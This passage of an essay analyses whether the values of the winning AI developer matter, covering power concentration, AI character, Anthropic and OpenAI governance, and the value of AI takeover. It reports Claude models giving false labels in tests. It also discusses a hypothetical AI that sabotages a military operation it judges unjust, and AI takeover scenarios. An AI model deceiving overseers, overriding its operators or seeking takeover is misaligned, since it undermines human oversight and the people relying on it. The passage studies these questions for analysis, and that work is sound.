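| 20% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 5.5 |

If q is 5%, aims that are twice as good matter about as much as Anthropic's estimated advantage in competence over OpenAI. If q is 20%, they matter as much as Anthropic's largest estimated advantage in competence over Meta or xAI. All these numbers are guesses, and the largest disagreements are about k.

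### The case that politics would stop mattering

Alexander thinks k is close to 1 for almost any plausible pair of winners. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written when Joe Biden was president, he first argues that most technologies have no lasting winner. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either has them or doesn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country that is behind has a slightly worse version.

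AI would resemble nuclear weapons only in a fast takeoff, in which it improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming overnight. But Alexander thinks an AI that became godlike overnight would almost certainly no longer do what its developers wanted, because they would have no time to fix the problems at one level before it reached the next. If he is right, a fast takeoff is the easiest way for a developer to gain lasting power, but it also makes the developer's AI hardest to align. A developer is then less likely to both align its AI and turn its lead into lasting power than it would be if the two were independent.

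Even if the AI did stay aligned, Alexander has trouble caring much about who wins. He thinks Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and nobody could revolt against the ruler of a world with such technology. Disputes over small businesses or racial inequality would become irrelevant once people could ask an AI for a personal utopia and change their bodies at will. There would be so much for everyone that the winner would only have to let people enjoy it. Alexander thinks Xi, Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet this "low bar", though a sadist would not. He concludes that which of them wins isn't important enough to justify lowering humanity's chance of survival. He would still want a particular person to win if they had worked out how to align AI and others refused to use the method.

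However, rulers also repress people for reasons other than fear. Some want everyone to follow their religion or ideology, and abundance would give them better tools for enforcing it. Alexander admits that some ideologues would be bad winners but thinks they are far from leading the field.

Abundance could also hide a loss of power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which voters are content because they are getting rich while a handful of people control the political decisions that matter. Alexander might reply that these voters are doing well, but in 2026 he sounded more worried about such an outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a world heading for an intelligence explosion that "either ends the world or dooms it to permanent techno-oligarchy". He doesn't say he has changed his mind about abundance, but it is hard to see why a permanent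 oligarchy would count as doom if any decent winner would be good enough.

The weakest part of Alexander's case is his list of disputes that would remain: when people may have children, who gets the nearest stars, what kinds of simulated world people may agree to live in, and whether someone may stimulate their brain so thoroughly that they never want to stop. He would be happy to leave all this to China's National People's Congress, the US Constitution or Meta's corporate charter. But these decisions could determine how many people ever live and what most of their lives are like. Whether they are minor depends on how close an ordinary utopia comes to the best possible future.

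### How good is an ordinary utopia?

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that even a very good future may not come close to the best feasible one. They call a future "near-best" if it achieves at least 90% of the best feasible future's value, and "mostly great" if it achieves at least half. They think the target is narrow, so few kinds of society would get close to the best future without aiming for it. A society like today's with plenty of everything and without its worst flaws would be a huge improvement for the people in it, but the gap between it and the best feasible future might be far larger than the gap between it and the present.

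One of their reasons is that the value of a future may be a product of several factors. Suppose there are five, such as how many people live, how well they live and how they treat artificial minds, and that a future can score from 0 to 1 on each. A future that scores 0.8 on all five is worth only 0.33 (0.8 to the fifth power). One that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth 0.1, so a single serious mistake can ruin an otherwise perfect future. If value were the average of the five scores, these futures would be worth 0.8 and 0.82, and eutopia would be much easier to reach. How the factors combine is a moral question, and people who think the factors should be added have more reason to agree with Alexander.

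Under the ratio rule, the choice of winner can still matter even if the target is narrow and every plausible winner would miss it. But a narrow target does make the winner's views on today's politics a poor guide to that choice. A founder with humane opinions on every current issue might still approve of artificial servants designed never to complain, and the future might contain far more of these servants than humans.

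### Would all winners end up with the same values?

Some people accept that the target is narrow but expect any winner to find it. They think even a dictator would learn from superintelligent advisers what makes a future valuable, come to want that future and bring it about. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, held this view, which the paper rejects. For convergence to produce a great future, most people with power would have to reach an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to act on it.

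Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any goal, so people with very different outlooks agree that they are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to break down once everyone has plenty of them. Today, someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that satisfying preferences matters both want to cure diseases. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to turn people into beings in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second could consider a disaster. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now may end up far apart after much more of it.

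Past moral progress doesn't show that everyone is heading towards the truth. People who hold modern values think history has been moving in the right direction. If China had industrialised first, or if Germany had won the Second World War, today's values might be less individualistic or more authoritarian, and people might feel just as sure they were an improvement. Many groups also won better treatment by campaigning for it, which chickens and future people can't do.

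AI advisers smarter than any human would help a ruler avoid factual errors and bad reasoning, which would end disagreements caused only by such mistakes. But politicians today choose advisers who share their general outlook, and ask them how to achieve their goals rather than whether the goals are wrong. A ruler might do the same with AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish between wanting particular things one believes are good and wanting whatever turns out to be good. Only someone with the second motive would change course on learning that their cause was mistaken, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people today have little of that motive.

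Moorhouse and MacAskill see obstacles to people converging on one moral view whether or not objective moral truths exist. If such truths exist, the correct view might strike most people as alien, and a winner who learned it might refuse to act on it. If they don't, nothing outside people's preferences would pull them towards one view. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure mattered would still have to agree on which experiences were best, and on which kinds of brain could produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect people with different starting points and ways of reflecting to reach the same answers.

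Wealth won't necessarily make winners altruistic either. A person has only so many uses for houses and cars, so a very rich winner with even a weak wish to do good might spend nearly all their money on doing good. But some selfish wishes have no limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival or live twice as long. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimate, billionaires could spend about $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes, but billionaires give away only about $50 billion, or about 6% of that.

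### Trade and threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in a future where a minority find the right values and trade with everyone else. For example, most people might want a comfortable society in our own galaxy, while a small group wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took the other galaxies, both could get almost everything they wanted. Similarly, if most people cared only slightly about the welfare of digital minds, a minority that cared a great deal could persuade them to improve it by offering a little in return.

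Trade is less likely to work when power is concentrated, because nobody can trade on behalf of a view that no one in power holds. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach the right values and act on them. If one randomly chosen person rules the world, the chance that somebody in power has those values is 0.1%. With five randomly chosen rulers it is about 0.5%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99%. AI founders aren't a random sample, and one right-minded person among 10,000 may not have much to trade with. But a single winner would need exceptionally good values to make up for such a large difference.

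Trade works best when people want different things, but it works badly when two groups both want to use every available resource in incompatible ways. People can also make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the worst cases could be worse than extinction. Shared power therefore needs some protection against extortion, which a sole ruler might not need because they would have no rivals to threaten. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that reliably provided this protection would be stable. Shared power can also go wrong if it means only majority rule, since a majority could ban something it barely cared about but a minority valued above all else.

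### The right values or open choices?

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a narrow target and little convergence don't give most people a reason to seek as much power as possible for themselves. Suppose someone holds a billionth of the world's power and multiplies it by a hundred over a lifetime. If nobody's values converge, this person would still get only a tiny fraction of the value that the future would have if they controlled everything. If beings with very different starting points do converge, the future will probably be much better, and improving the chance of survival or the quality of that future would accomplish more than gaining power. Moorhouse and MacAskill make an exception for anyone who can enormously multiply their own power, which might include the head of a leading AI developer.

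This exception doesn't give outsiders a reason to support the founder. If values don't converge, the founder's values will almost certainly differ from an outsider's, and if the target is narrow, even small differences may lose most of the value. If nearly everyone's values converge, many different winners would be good enough, provided they reflect and act on the result. Backing a particular founder for having the right values makes the most sense in an intermediate case, where people like the founder and the outsider converge with each other but other people don't. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such cases are less likely, because what people have in common isn't specific enough to lead them all to the same narrow target. A founder whose values would make the future somewhat better, though far from the best, could still be worth supporting.

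MacAskill argues that people know so little about the best feasible future that committing to any vision of it now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. In viatopia, the risk of existential catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully, with many options still open.

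A good winner would then be one that reliably gives up power, even if its moral views are unremarkable. Fewer of the conditions that reduce q also have to hold for such a winner's values to affect the long-run future. A founder who wants to rule well has to keep wanting that for decades, but one who wants to share power has to act on that wish only until other people are strong enough to stop anyone from taking the power back.

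Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He would have an AI work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, rather than give it its programmers' values. The AI would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over who programmed the AI. If every programmer applied the same procedure to all of humanity, none would gain by being first. The winner's values would then matter mainly in the decision to use the procedure. Its safety competence would matter a great deal, because the procedure is much harder to specify than obedience to an owner.

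But people would still have plenty to fight over. Someone has to decide who counts as humanity, how far people's idealised views may depart from their present ones, and how to resolve contradictions between their wishes. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument against convergence applies here, since different choices could produce very different results. If idealised people agreed on very little, the AI would do very little, and other institutions would have to make the remaining decisions. The proposal also offers nothing to a would-be dictator who cares about getting his way now rather than about what he would want on reflection.

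A slower option is a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once safe, would deliberate before committing to a future. MacAskill mentions it as one form that viatopia could take. Advanced AI might make this reflection very fast, since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect each person to be able to run billions of simulations of themselves thinking for millions of years. But Torges summarises *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), another Forethought article, with the line "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." A person could learn overnight what a simulated self concluded after a million years without having become someone who accepts it. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point when they imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

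If reflection takes generations, someone has to prevent both catastrophe and a seizure of power in the meantime. The winner could appoint itself caretaker, but a caretaker who decides when humanity has reflected enough is hard to distinguish from a ruler. This is another reason to prefer a winner that shares power early, even though sharing power makes threats and disputes harder to prevent.

### The values that developers train into AI

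A developer can also influence the future through the character of its AI, even if its founders never gain lasting power. MacAskill and Davidson define character as the stable dispositions, such as honesty, obedience or altruism, that shape how an agent deals with ethically significant situations. They expect AI to advise leaders, draft laws and run whole organisations, so its character could affect almost every important decision. Small differences in character could add up over hundreds of millions of conversations, or matter a great deal in one crisis.

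They give examples of people whose character mattered in this way. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite alert of American missiles and was required to report it. He correctly judged it a false alarm and didn't pass it on. In 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering, but the commanders refused and the coup collapsed. AI may one day hold jobs like these. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general who tells an AI to build a regiment of AI systems loyal only to him and able to break the law. An AI would comply if it obeyed the law itself but had no rule against building AI that breaks it. An AI with a different character would refuse and report him. If militaries used AI that would refuse, they would keep some of the protection that Ball fears they will lose when they replace their soldiers.

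MacAskill and Davidson think the main argument against their view is that competition and human instructions will leave developers little choice about an AI's character. Companies whose models refuse too much or annoy customers may lose business, and armies may not buy models that refuse orders. Customers may be able to choose the character they want. People who want to misuse an AI can ignore its objections, split up the task, retrain the model or use prompts that get round its limits. Even if an AI ran most of a company, its advice on how much computing power to devote to alignment would probably matter less than the priorities of the company's human leaders.

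They agree that these pressures narrow the options but don't think the pressures decide everything. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok already behave differently, and their makers are all still in business. If one developer is far ahead at the critical time, it may face little competition. Some changes to a model's behavior would also cost its developer almost nothing. For example, constitutional crises are too rare for customers to choose a model by how it behaves in one. Early choices could also last, because people's first experiences of AI shape what they expect, and each generation of AI helps to build the next. If people get used to AI that refuses to help with wrongdoing, they may be horrified by one that doesn't.

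These are good reasons to think that character matters, but a developer far ahead of its competitors is freer to remove its AI's good character as well as to create it. Character limits an AI's customers much more than its owner, because the owner can train a new version that obeys. The special forces commanders' refusal worked because the coup's leaders couldn't replace them with obedient copies.

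A more ethical character isn't always safer either, as the false labels that Claude models gave in Lynch and colleagues' tests suggest. MacAskill and Davidson imagine an AI with excellent values that sabotages a military operation it reasonably believes to be unjust. The government then replaces it with a rival that simply follows orders. They claim only that the choice between ethical and obedient AI has large consequences, not that AI should always be ethical. The choice could also affect survival, since an AI that ended up with the wrong goals but disliked taking risks might cooperate with people instead of trying to take over.

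One suggestion, "compromise alignment", addresses both the owner's freedom and the danger of a backlash. Developers would agree on their AI's behaviour in advance with a broad coalition of powerful people, possibly including rival governments. Ideally, outsiders could check that the AI followed the agreement. A government six months behind in AI might then have less reason to attack its rival's data centres, because it would know that the rival's AI wouldn't help to overthrow it. The agreement would also constrain the winner, if the checks covered the models it used internally as well as those it sold.

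## Can anyone tell which developer has the better values?

Outsiders would need such an agreement less if they could tell in advance which developer had good intentions. They can judge a company's safety competence, at least roughly, from its models and its mistakes, but nobody can test what its chief executive would do with power over everyone else. Every chief executive has a reason to give a reassuring answer if asked.

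Evidence of good values is strong only if a developer with bad values would probably not have produced it. Suppose a company's leaders seem equally likely to share power after winning or to keep it. If 95% of leaders who meant to share power would promise to do so, and 90% of those who meant to keep it would too, then the promise raises the chance that they would share it from 50% to only 51%. But suppose 60% of leaders who meant to share power would give up a valuable contract over a principle, and only 20% of the others would. Seeing them give up the contract would raise the chance from 50% to 75%.

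Public statements are the easiest evidence to fake. The rules a company publishes for its AI are a little harder to fake, because outsiders can compare them with what the AI does. Governance, meaning the legal arrangements that determine who can overrule whom, takes some control away from a company's leaders if it works. Choices that lose a company money or position are usually the hardest to fake.

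### What leaders said about handing decisions to AI

In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of several companies argued publicly about whether people should eventually let superintelligent AI make some of society's decisions, which critics call "handover". OpenAI opposed it in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. It proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. OpenAI said that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its own future, and it asked every leading developer to promise the same.

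Sam Altman said that he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that such remarks were aimed at Anthropic, although the critics did not name it. Her sources said that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, and that the same would apply to any decision that AI demonstrably makes better.

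Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei. In February he told The New York Times that he wanted people to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had said that humans should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

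Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his view that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he distinguished between letting AI do tasks, such as driving or designing drugs, and letting it govern people. He accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about human agency while selling ever more capable automation.

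This distinction answers the comparison with self-driving cars. It is a weaker answer to the passage about the economy, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, though he cited *Machines of Loving Grace* in support of human authority. Both sides can quote that essay, because it describes an AI-run economy but presents it as only one possibility.

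Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. He also says that handover is extremely unpopular with the public. If so, Amodei would probably have denied supporting it whatever he believed, and Altman and Wang had a commercial reason to oppose it loudly. What Amodei wrote in 2024, before the subject became politically dangerous for his company, is somewhat better evidence of his opinions than what any of the three said in November 2026 is of theirs.

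Mills's report has its own weaknesses. Her sources on Anthropic are anonymous, and "some employees" could mean a few dozen people in a company of more than 5,000. The most striking evidence, a slide describing Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", is several years old and came out in litigation.

Even reliable knowledge of what these leaders believe wouldn't settle whose values are better. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that it is extremely common in AI safety circles to expect a handover to AI, and that some people there think a handover would be good. Someone who thinks a wise AI would govern better than people do should count support for a handover in Anthropic's favour. Someone who cares only about survival has a reason to object, because a permanent handover would arguably displace humanity even if people had agreed to it. A developer's values on this question could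 therefore affect the chance of survival as well as the quality of the future.

### Rules that a company publishes for its AI

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude that describes how the model should behave and why. The Week puts its length at 23,000 words and quotes its statement that Claude "should not even tell white lies". OpenAI publishes similar rules for its models in the Model Spec.

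Outsiders can hold a company to rules like these. Claude models clearly broke the rule about lying when they gave false labels in Lynch and colleagues' tests, and the breach is easier to recognise because Anthropic had published the rule. It was more likely a failure of competence, in which training did not produce the behaviour Anthropic intended, than a sign that Anthropic secretly wanted a dishonest model.

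Published rules are therefore better evidence of what a company wants its AI to be like than of what its leaders would do with power. Companies can rewrite the rules, and outsiders can usually test only the models on sale. The rule that Anthropic's spokesperson cited, against undermining human oversight, makes an AI less likely to take over, but the humans who oversee Claude most closely are Anthropic's own staff. If they meant to misuse their power, an AI that never resisted them would help them do it.

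### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders?

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October, describes two bodies meant to keep control away from ordinary investors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026).

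The Trust's majority is weaker than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains how the seven seats on the board work:

| Seats | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust |
| 3 | Other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority of votes |
| 1 | The Trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent |

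The Trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats without the founders' cooperation. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, and its three directors could not outvote the other four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, after which the Trust would take over. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

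The Trust was not clearly in charge before the flotation either. In early October it had the right to choose four of the seven directors, but one of those seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check all of its powers.

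The founders' special share protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks for profit, but it also protects the founders from everyone else. The arrangement is reassuring only if the founders have good values, which is what the governance was supposed to help establish. Wise reports that Anthropic defends the share by arguing that the founders are especially well equipped to be stewards of its mission.

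The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Keeping these promises would be expensive, so they are good evidence that the founders aren't mainly after money. They are weaker evidence that the founders aren't after power, since someone who wanted to control the future could give away most of a fortune and still control the company building it.

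### OpenAI's nonprofit and its mission

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit has more power over its company than the Trust has over Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit corporation, and its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, a Fortune article, that the nonprofit had given up 74% of its control and kept 26%. But 26% is the nonprofit's share of the company's stock, which determines its share of the profit. Its power to choose the directors comes from a separate class of shares.

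The Foundation may still struggle to use this power. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the new structure in October 2025, the two boards had nearly the same members, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The safety committee had four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff. The structure is also weak evidence of good intentions among OpenAI's leaders, because they originally planned to leave the nonprofit with much less control and changed the plan under pressure from the attorneys general.

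OpenAI has also had the only real test of whether a board can remove the head of a leading AI company. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, writes that the nonprofit's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who removed him then left. The board had the legal right to fire him, but it could not run the company without the staff and investors.

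Anthropic's directors might face the same pressure if they tried to remove Amodei or stop a profitable model. Nearly all of Anthropic's employees became millionaires when the company went public, according to The Week, so a decision that sank the share price would cost them a great deal. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test of Anthropic's structure will come when serving the public benefit becomes expensive.

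Gioino also traced OpenAI's mission through its tax filings, which contain six versions of it. In the filings for 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, which came out in November 2025, it was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who noticed the change, fears that OpenAI's boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it.

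Two deletions that got less attention than "safely" are more relevant to how OpenAI would use its power. Every earlier wording included freedom from any need for financial return and the aim of distributing AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. The new wording includes neither, and benefits that reached all of humanity could still be very unequal.

However, the edit is weak evidence that OpenAI's aims have changed. Since 2018, its Charter has described the mission in nearly the same words as the new filing. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general to put the mission ahead of profit in decisions about safety and security, and that agreement has far more legal force than a sentence on a tax form.

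### Limits on military use

Anthropic was penalized for acting on its stated values in 2026, in a dispute with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The department wanted Anthropic to remove contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was willing to do other military work but refused to drop these two limits. The department then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can also damage a company's business with other government contractors.

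In an exchange with the activist Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduces, Amodei listed this clash among choices that he said had helped safety at a high commercial cost. The list also includes strict safeguards against biological weapons, support for a California AI safety law and a refusal to sell to companies in China. Calvin had made his own list, including Anthropic's $500 billion in deals for computing power, the end of its pledge to pause, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of these better, but he was proud of the overall record. He added that a critic could find an ulterior motive for any choice on his own list. thezvi grants that the choices were costly, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

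Most of the items on Amodei's list, like OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn, concern willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The Department of War dispute is unusual because it was about how someone would use AI that worked as intended. It also concerned autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the technologies that matter most for human takeover because they reduce a ruler's need for loyal soldiers and informers.

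There are several reasons not to treat Anthropic's refusal as strong evidence of good values. Amodei told CBS in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first, so this limit may not be permanent. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic recruit researchers who dislike military work. More importantly, refusing to give a government certain powers is different from refusing to hold them oneself. And people who think an elected government should decide how to defend the country may see a private company's veto as a sign of bad values.

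Even so, a cautious observer might conclude that one developer is more likely than another to share power. Suppose that A has a 75% chance of sharing power if it wins and B has a 50% chance. Suppose also that sharing power would make the future twice as good as keeping it, and that there is a 20% chance that the winner's aims prevail at all. If a future without shared power is worth 1, the two futures are worth:

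- under A: 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 1.15
- under B: 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.10

A's future is then only about 1.05 times as good as B's, even though the evidence about A was fairly strong. If sharing power made the future ten times as good, A's would be 1.24 times as good as B's. So evidence this uncertain matters a lot only to people who think the winner's aims could make an enormous difference.

### When every founder has the best values

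Holden Karnofsky warns that people will be overconfident about who the good guys are, and his warning applies most strongly to the founders of AI companies. Musk helped start OpenAI because he distrusted DeepMind, and his co-founders soon came to distrust him. A former Anthropic employee, quoted in The Week's digest, said that many of the company's staff believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit, and so think it is "responsible" for Anthropic "to acquire more power". Staff at OpenAI or xAI could say the same just as sincerely.

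"Help the developer with the best values to win" is strange advice, because rivals who follow it will work against each other. If the founders of five companies each believe that their own values are the best, at least four are wrong. A founder whose evidence is no better than the others' should put his chance of being right at 20% or less. Outsiders have a similar problem, since they usually judge a developer's values by comparing them with their own.

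Founders can also overestimate their safety competence, but they have a selfish reason to find out if they're wrong, because an AI takeover would harm them as much as their rivals. Outsiders with very different politics can run the same tests and compare the results. A company that learns a rival has better alignment methods has a reason to copy them, while learning that the rival has different plans for the world gives it a reason to try harder to win.

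A commenter on LessWrong concluded from this difference that safety-focused organisations such as Anthropic should give much more priority to preventing accidents than to preventing misuse. The commenter argued that everyone with a stake in the outcome can agree that extinction and permanent disempowerment are bad, whereas efforts against misuse tend to draw an organisation into conflicts that are closer to zero-sum, where one side gains mostly at the other's expense.

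The model by Armstrong and colleagues makes this precise. Suppose that A and B are the only developers and that each, as before, values the other's safe victory at 1 − e. If the winner's AI is safe with probability s, and A wins with probability p, their expected payoffs are:

- A: s × (1 − e × (1 − p))
- B: s × (1 − e × p)

Adding these gives s × (2 − e), which doesn't contain p. Changing the developers' chances of winning therefore moves value from one to the other without changing the total. Suppose s is 0.7, e is 0.4, and each developer has an even chance of winning. Both payoffs are 0.56. If A's chance of winning rises to 60%, A's payoff rises to 0.588 and B's falls to 0.532. If s rises to 0.8 instead, both payoffs rise to 0.64. Both developers should support the safety improvement, but B should resist anything that helps A win.

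Only the choice of winner is zero-sum here. Both developers might prefer an agreement about how any winner must behave. If AI is safe, an even chance of winning gives each developer an average of 0.8, so both would do better under an agreement to share power that gave each of them 0.9. Rivals can therefore work together to prevent misuse, provided that the rules bind whoever wins. The commenter's objection is strongest against a company that tries to prevent misuse by winning the race.

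### Differences that are plain enough to act on

People can still sometimes compare values. Scott Alexander rejects a winner who would enjoy other people's suffering, and people can agree with him on that without agreeing on what the best future would be like. They can also reject a winner who plans to rule forever, because everyone outside the ruler's circle would be worse off. A useful check is whether supporters of the other developers, who disagree with one another about most things, would all make the same objection.

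Evidence of bad values is also easier to trust than evidence of good ones, because a developer has reason to fake generosity but not a hunger for power. Private messages, and actions that contradict a leader's public image, therefore deserve extra weight. For example, the emails in which OpenAI's co-founders objected to the control Musk was demanding are more informative than a mission statement, though Musk denied wanting to control the final AGI.

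The differences between Anthropic and OpenAI don't pass this check. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use counts in its favour, at least for people who share its view of surveillance and autonomous weapons. On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit can replace the company's directors, while Anthropic's founders have just acquired extra votes. Both chief executives say that people should stay in control. A reasonable person could weigh these facts and lean towards either company, but could not expect the other company's supporters to agree.

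Amodei, among others, thinks the difference between democratic and authoritarian governments is plain enough. A government that already imprisons its critics has shown what it does with power, which is better evidence than anything a start-up can offer. An official in Beijing could answer that Washington punished a company for refusing to help with mass surveillance. The two governments still aren't equally bad, since American companies can refuse their government's demands, sue it and criticise it in public. But the case for an American winner then rests on those freedoms, and it would weaken if the winner or its government could take them away.

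## What if the most competent developer has the worse values?

The hardest case when choosing a winner is a company with careful engineers and an untrustworthy chief executive. The engineers' skill makes AI takeover less likely, and so makes the chief executive more likely to get what he wants. If a rival has weaker engineers and a better leader, the two reasons for preferring a winner favour different companies. The ratio rule settles many such cases, but it assumes that a failed transition is worth 0, which matters a great deal if some human rulers would be worse than AI.

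*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes the general problem. People can use an AI to set up a dictatorship only if it does roughly what they want, so progress on alignment removes a cause of AI takeover but also an obstacle to human takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this trade-off depends on circumstances. In principle, some methods could make AI takeover less likely without making human takeover easier, but they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier.

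### Putting a value on AI takeover

Let U be the expected value of the future if AI takes over, on the same scale as V, where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. Leaving aside other ways to fail, a developer's victory is then worth:

S × V + (1 − S) × U

This equals U + S × (V − U). A more competent developer has a higher S, which improves the outcome if V is greater than U and worsens it if V is less than U.

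For example, suppose a developer's leaders would create a future with more suffering than good, so that V is −0.2, and that an AI takeover would leave nothing of value, so that U is 0. If the developer has a 90% chance of keeping its AI under control, the expected value of its victory is 0.9 × −0.2 = −0.18. If the chance is 50%, the expected value is −0.10, so if this developer is going to win, it is better for it to be less competent at safety.

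U also affects the choice between developers who would both do better than AI. A is now the better winner when S_A × (V_A − U) is greater than S_B × (V_B − U). The table uses the earlier case, where A offers a 90% chance of survival and a future worth 0.3, while B offers a 70% chance and a future worth 0.5.

| Value of AI takeover (U) | A's victory | B's victory | Better winner |
|---|---|---|---|
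| −0.5 | 0.22 | 0.20 | A |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.35 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | B |

The two are equal when U is −0.4. An AI takeover would therefore have to be much worse than extinction for A's extra 20 points of survival to make up for its worse future. The better an AI takeover would be, the less a winner's safety competence is worth.

People disagree about U partly because they disagree about what would happen. Redwood Research studies how to control misaligned AI, and its *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats the number of deaths as very uncertain. According to the notes, even if many people survived, they would probably lose their power and the future would be much less good. U could then be above 0 but far below V.

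The choice of U also depends on moral views. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an EA Forum post, considers total utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by the total wellbeing in it, regardless of whose it is. The post argues that, on this view, a future run by unaligned AI is not clearly worse in expectation than the alternatives. Much depends on whether such AIs would be conscious or would create conscious beings, and the post finds considerations on both sides. It finds alignment work much more clearly beneficial from the two other moral perspectives it examines. People who care specifically about what humans want should therefore choose a lower U than a total utilitarian would.

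### The careful tyrant and the survival-only standard

The survival-only standard ranks a 90% chance of survival above a 50% chance, even when V is −0.2. Its supporters can argue that survivors might eventually overthrow a tyrant, while nobody can reverse extinction. This is a good reason to think that V is rarely negative. But V is an average over everything that might happen after humanity survives, including a later revolution, so if V is still −0.2, supporters can't count the possibility of recovery again.

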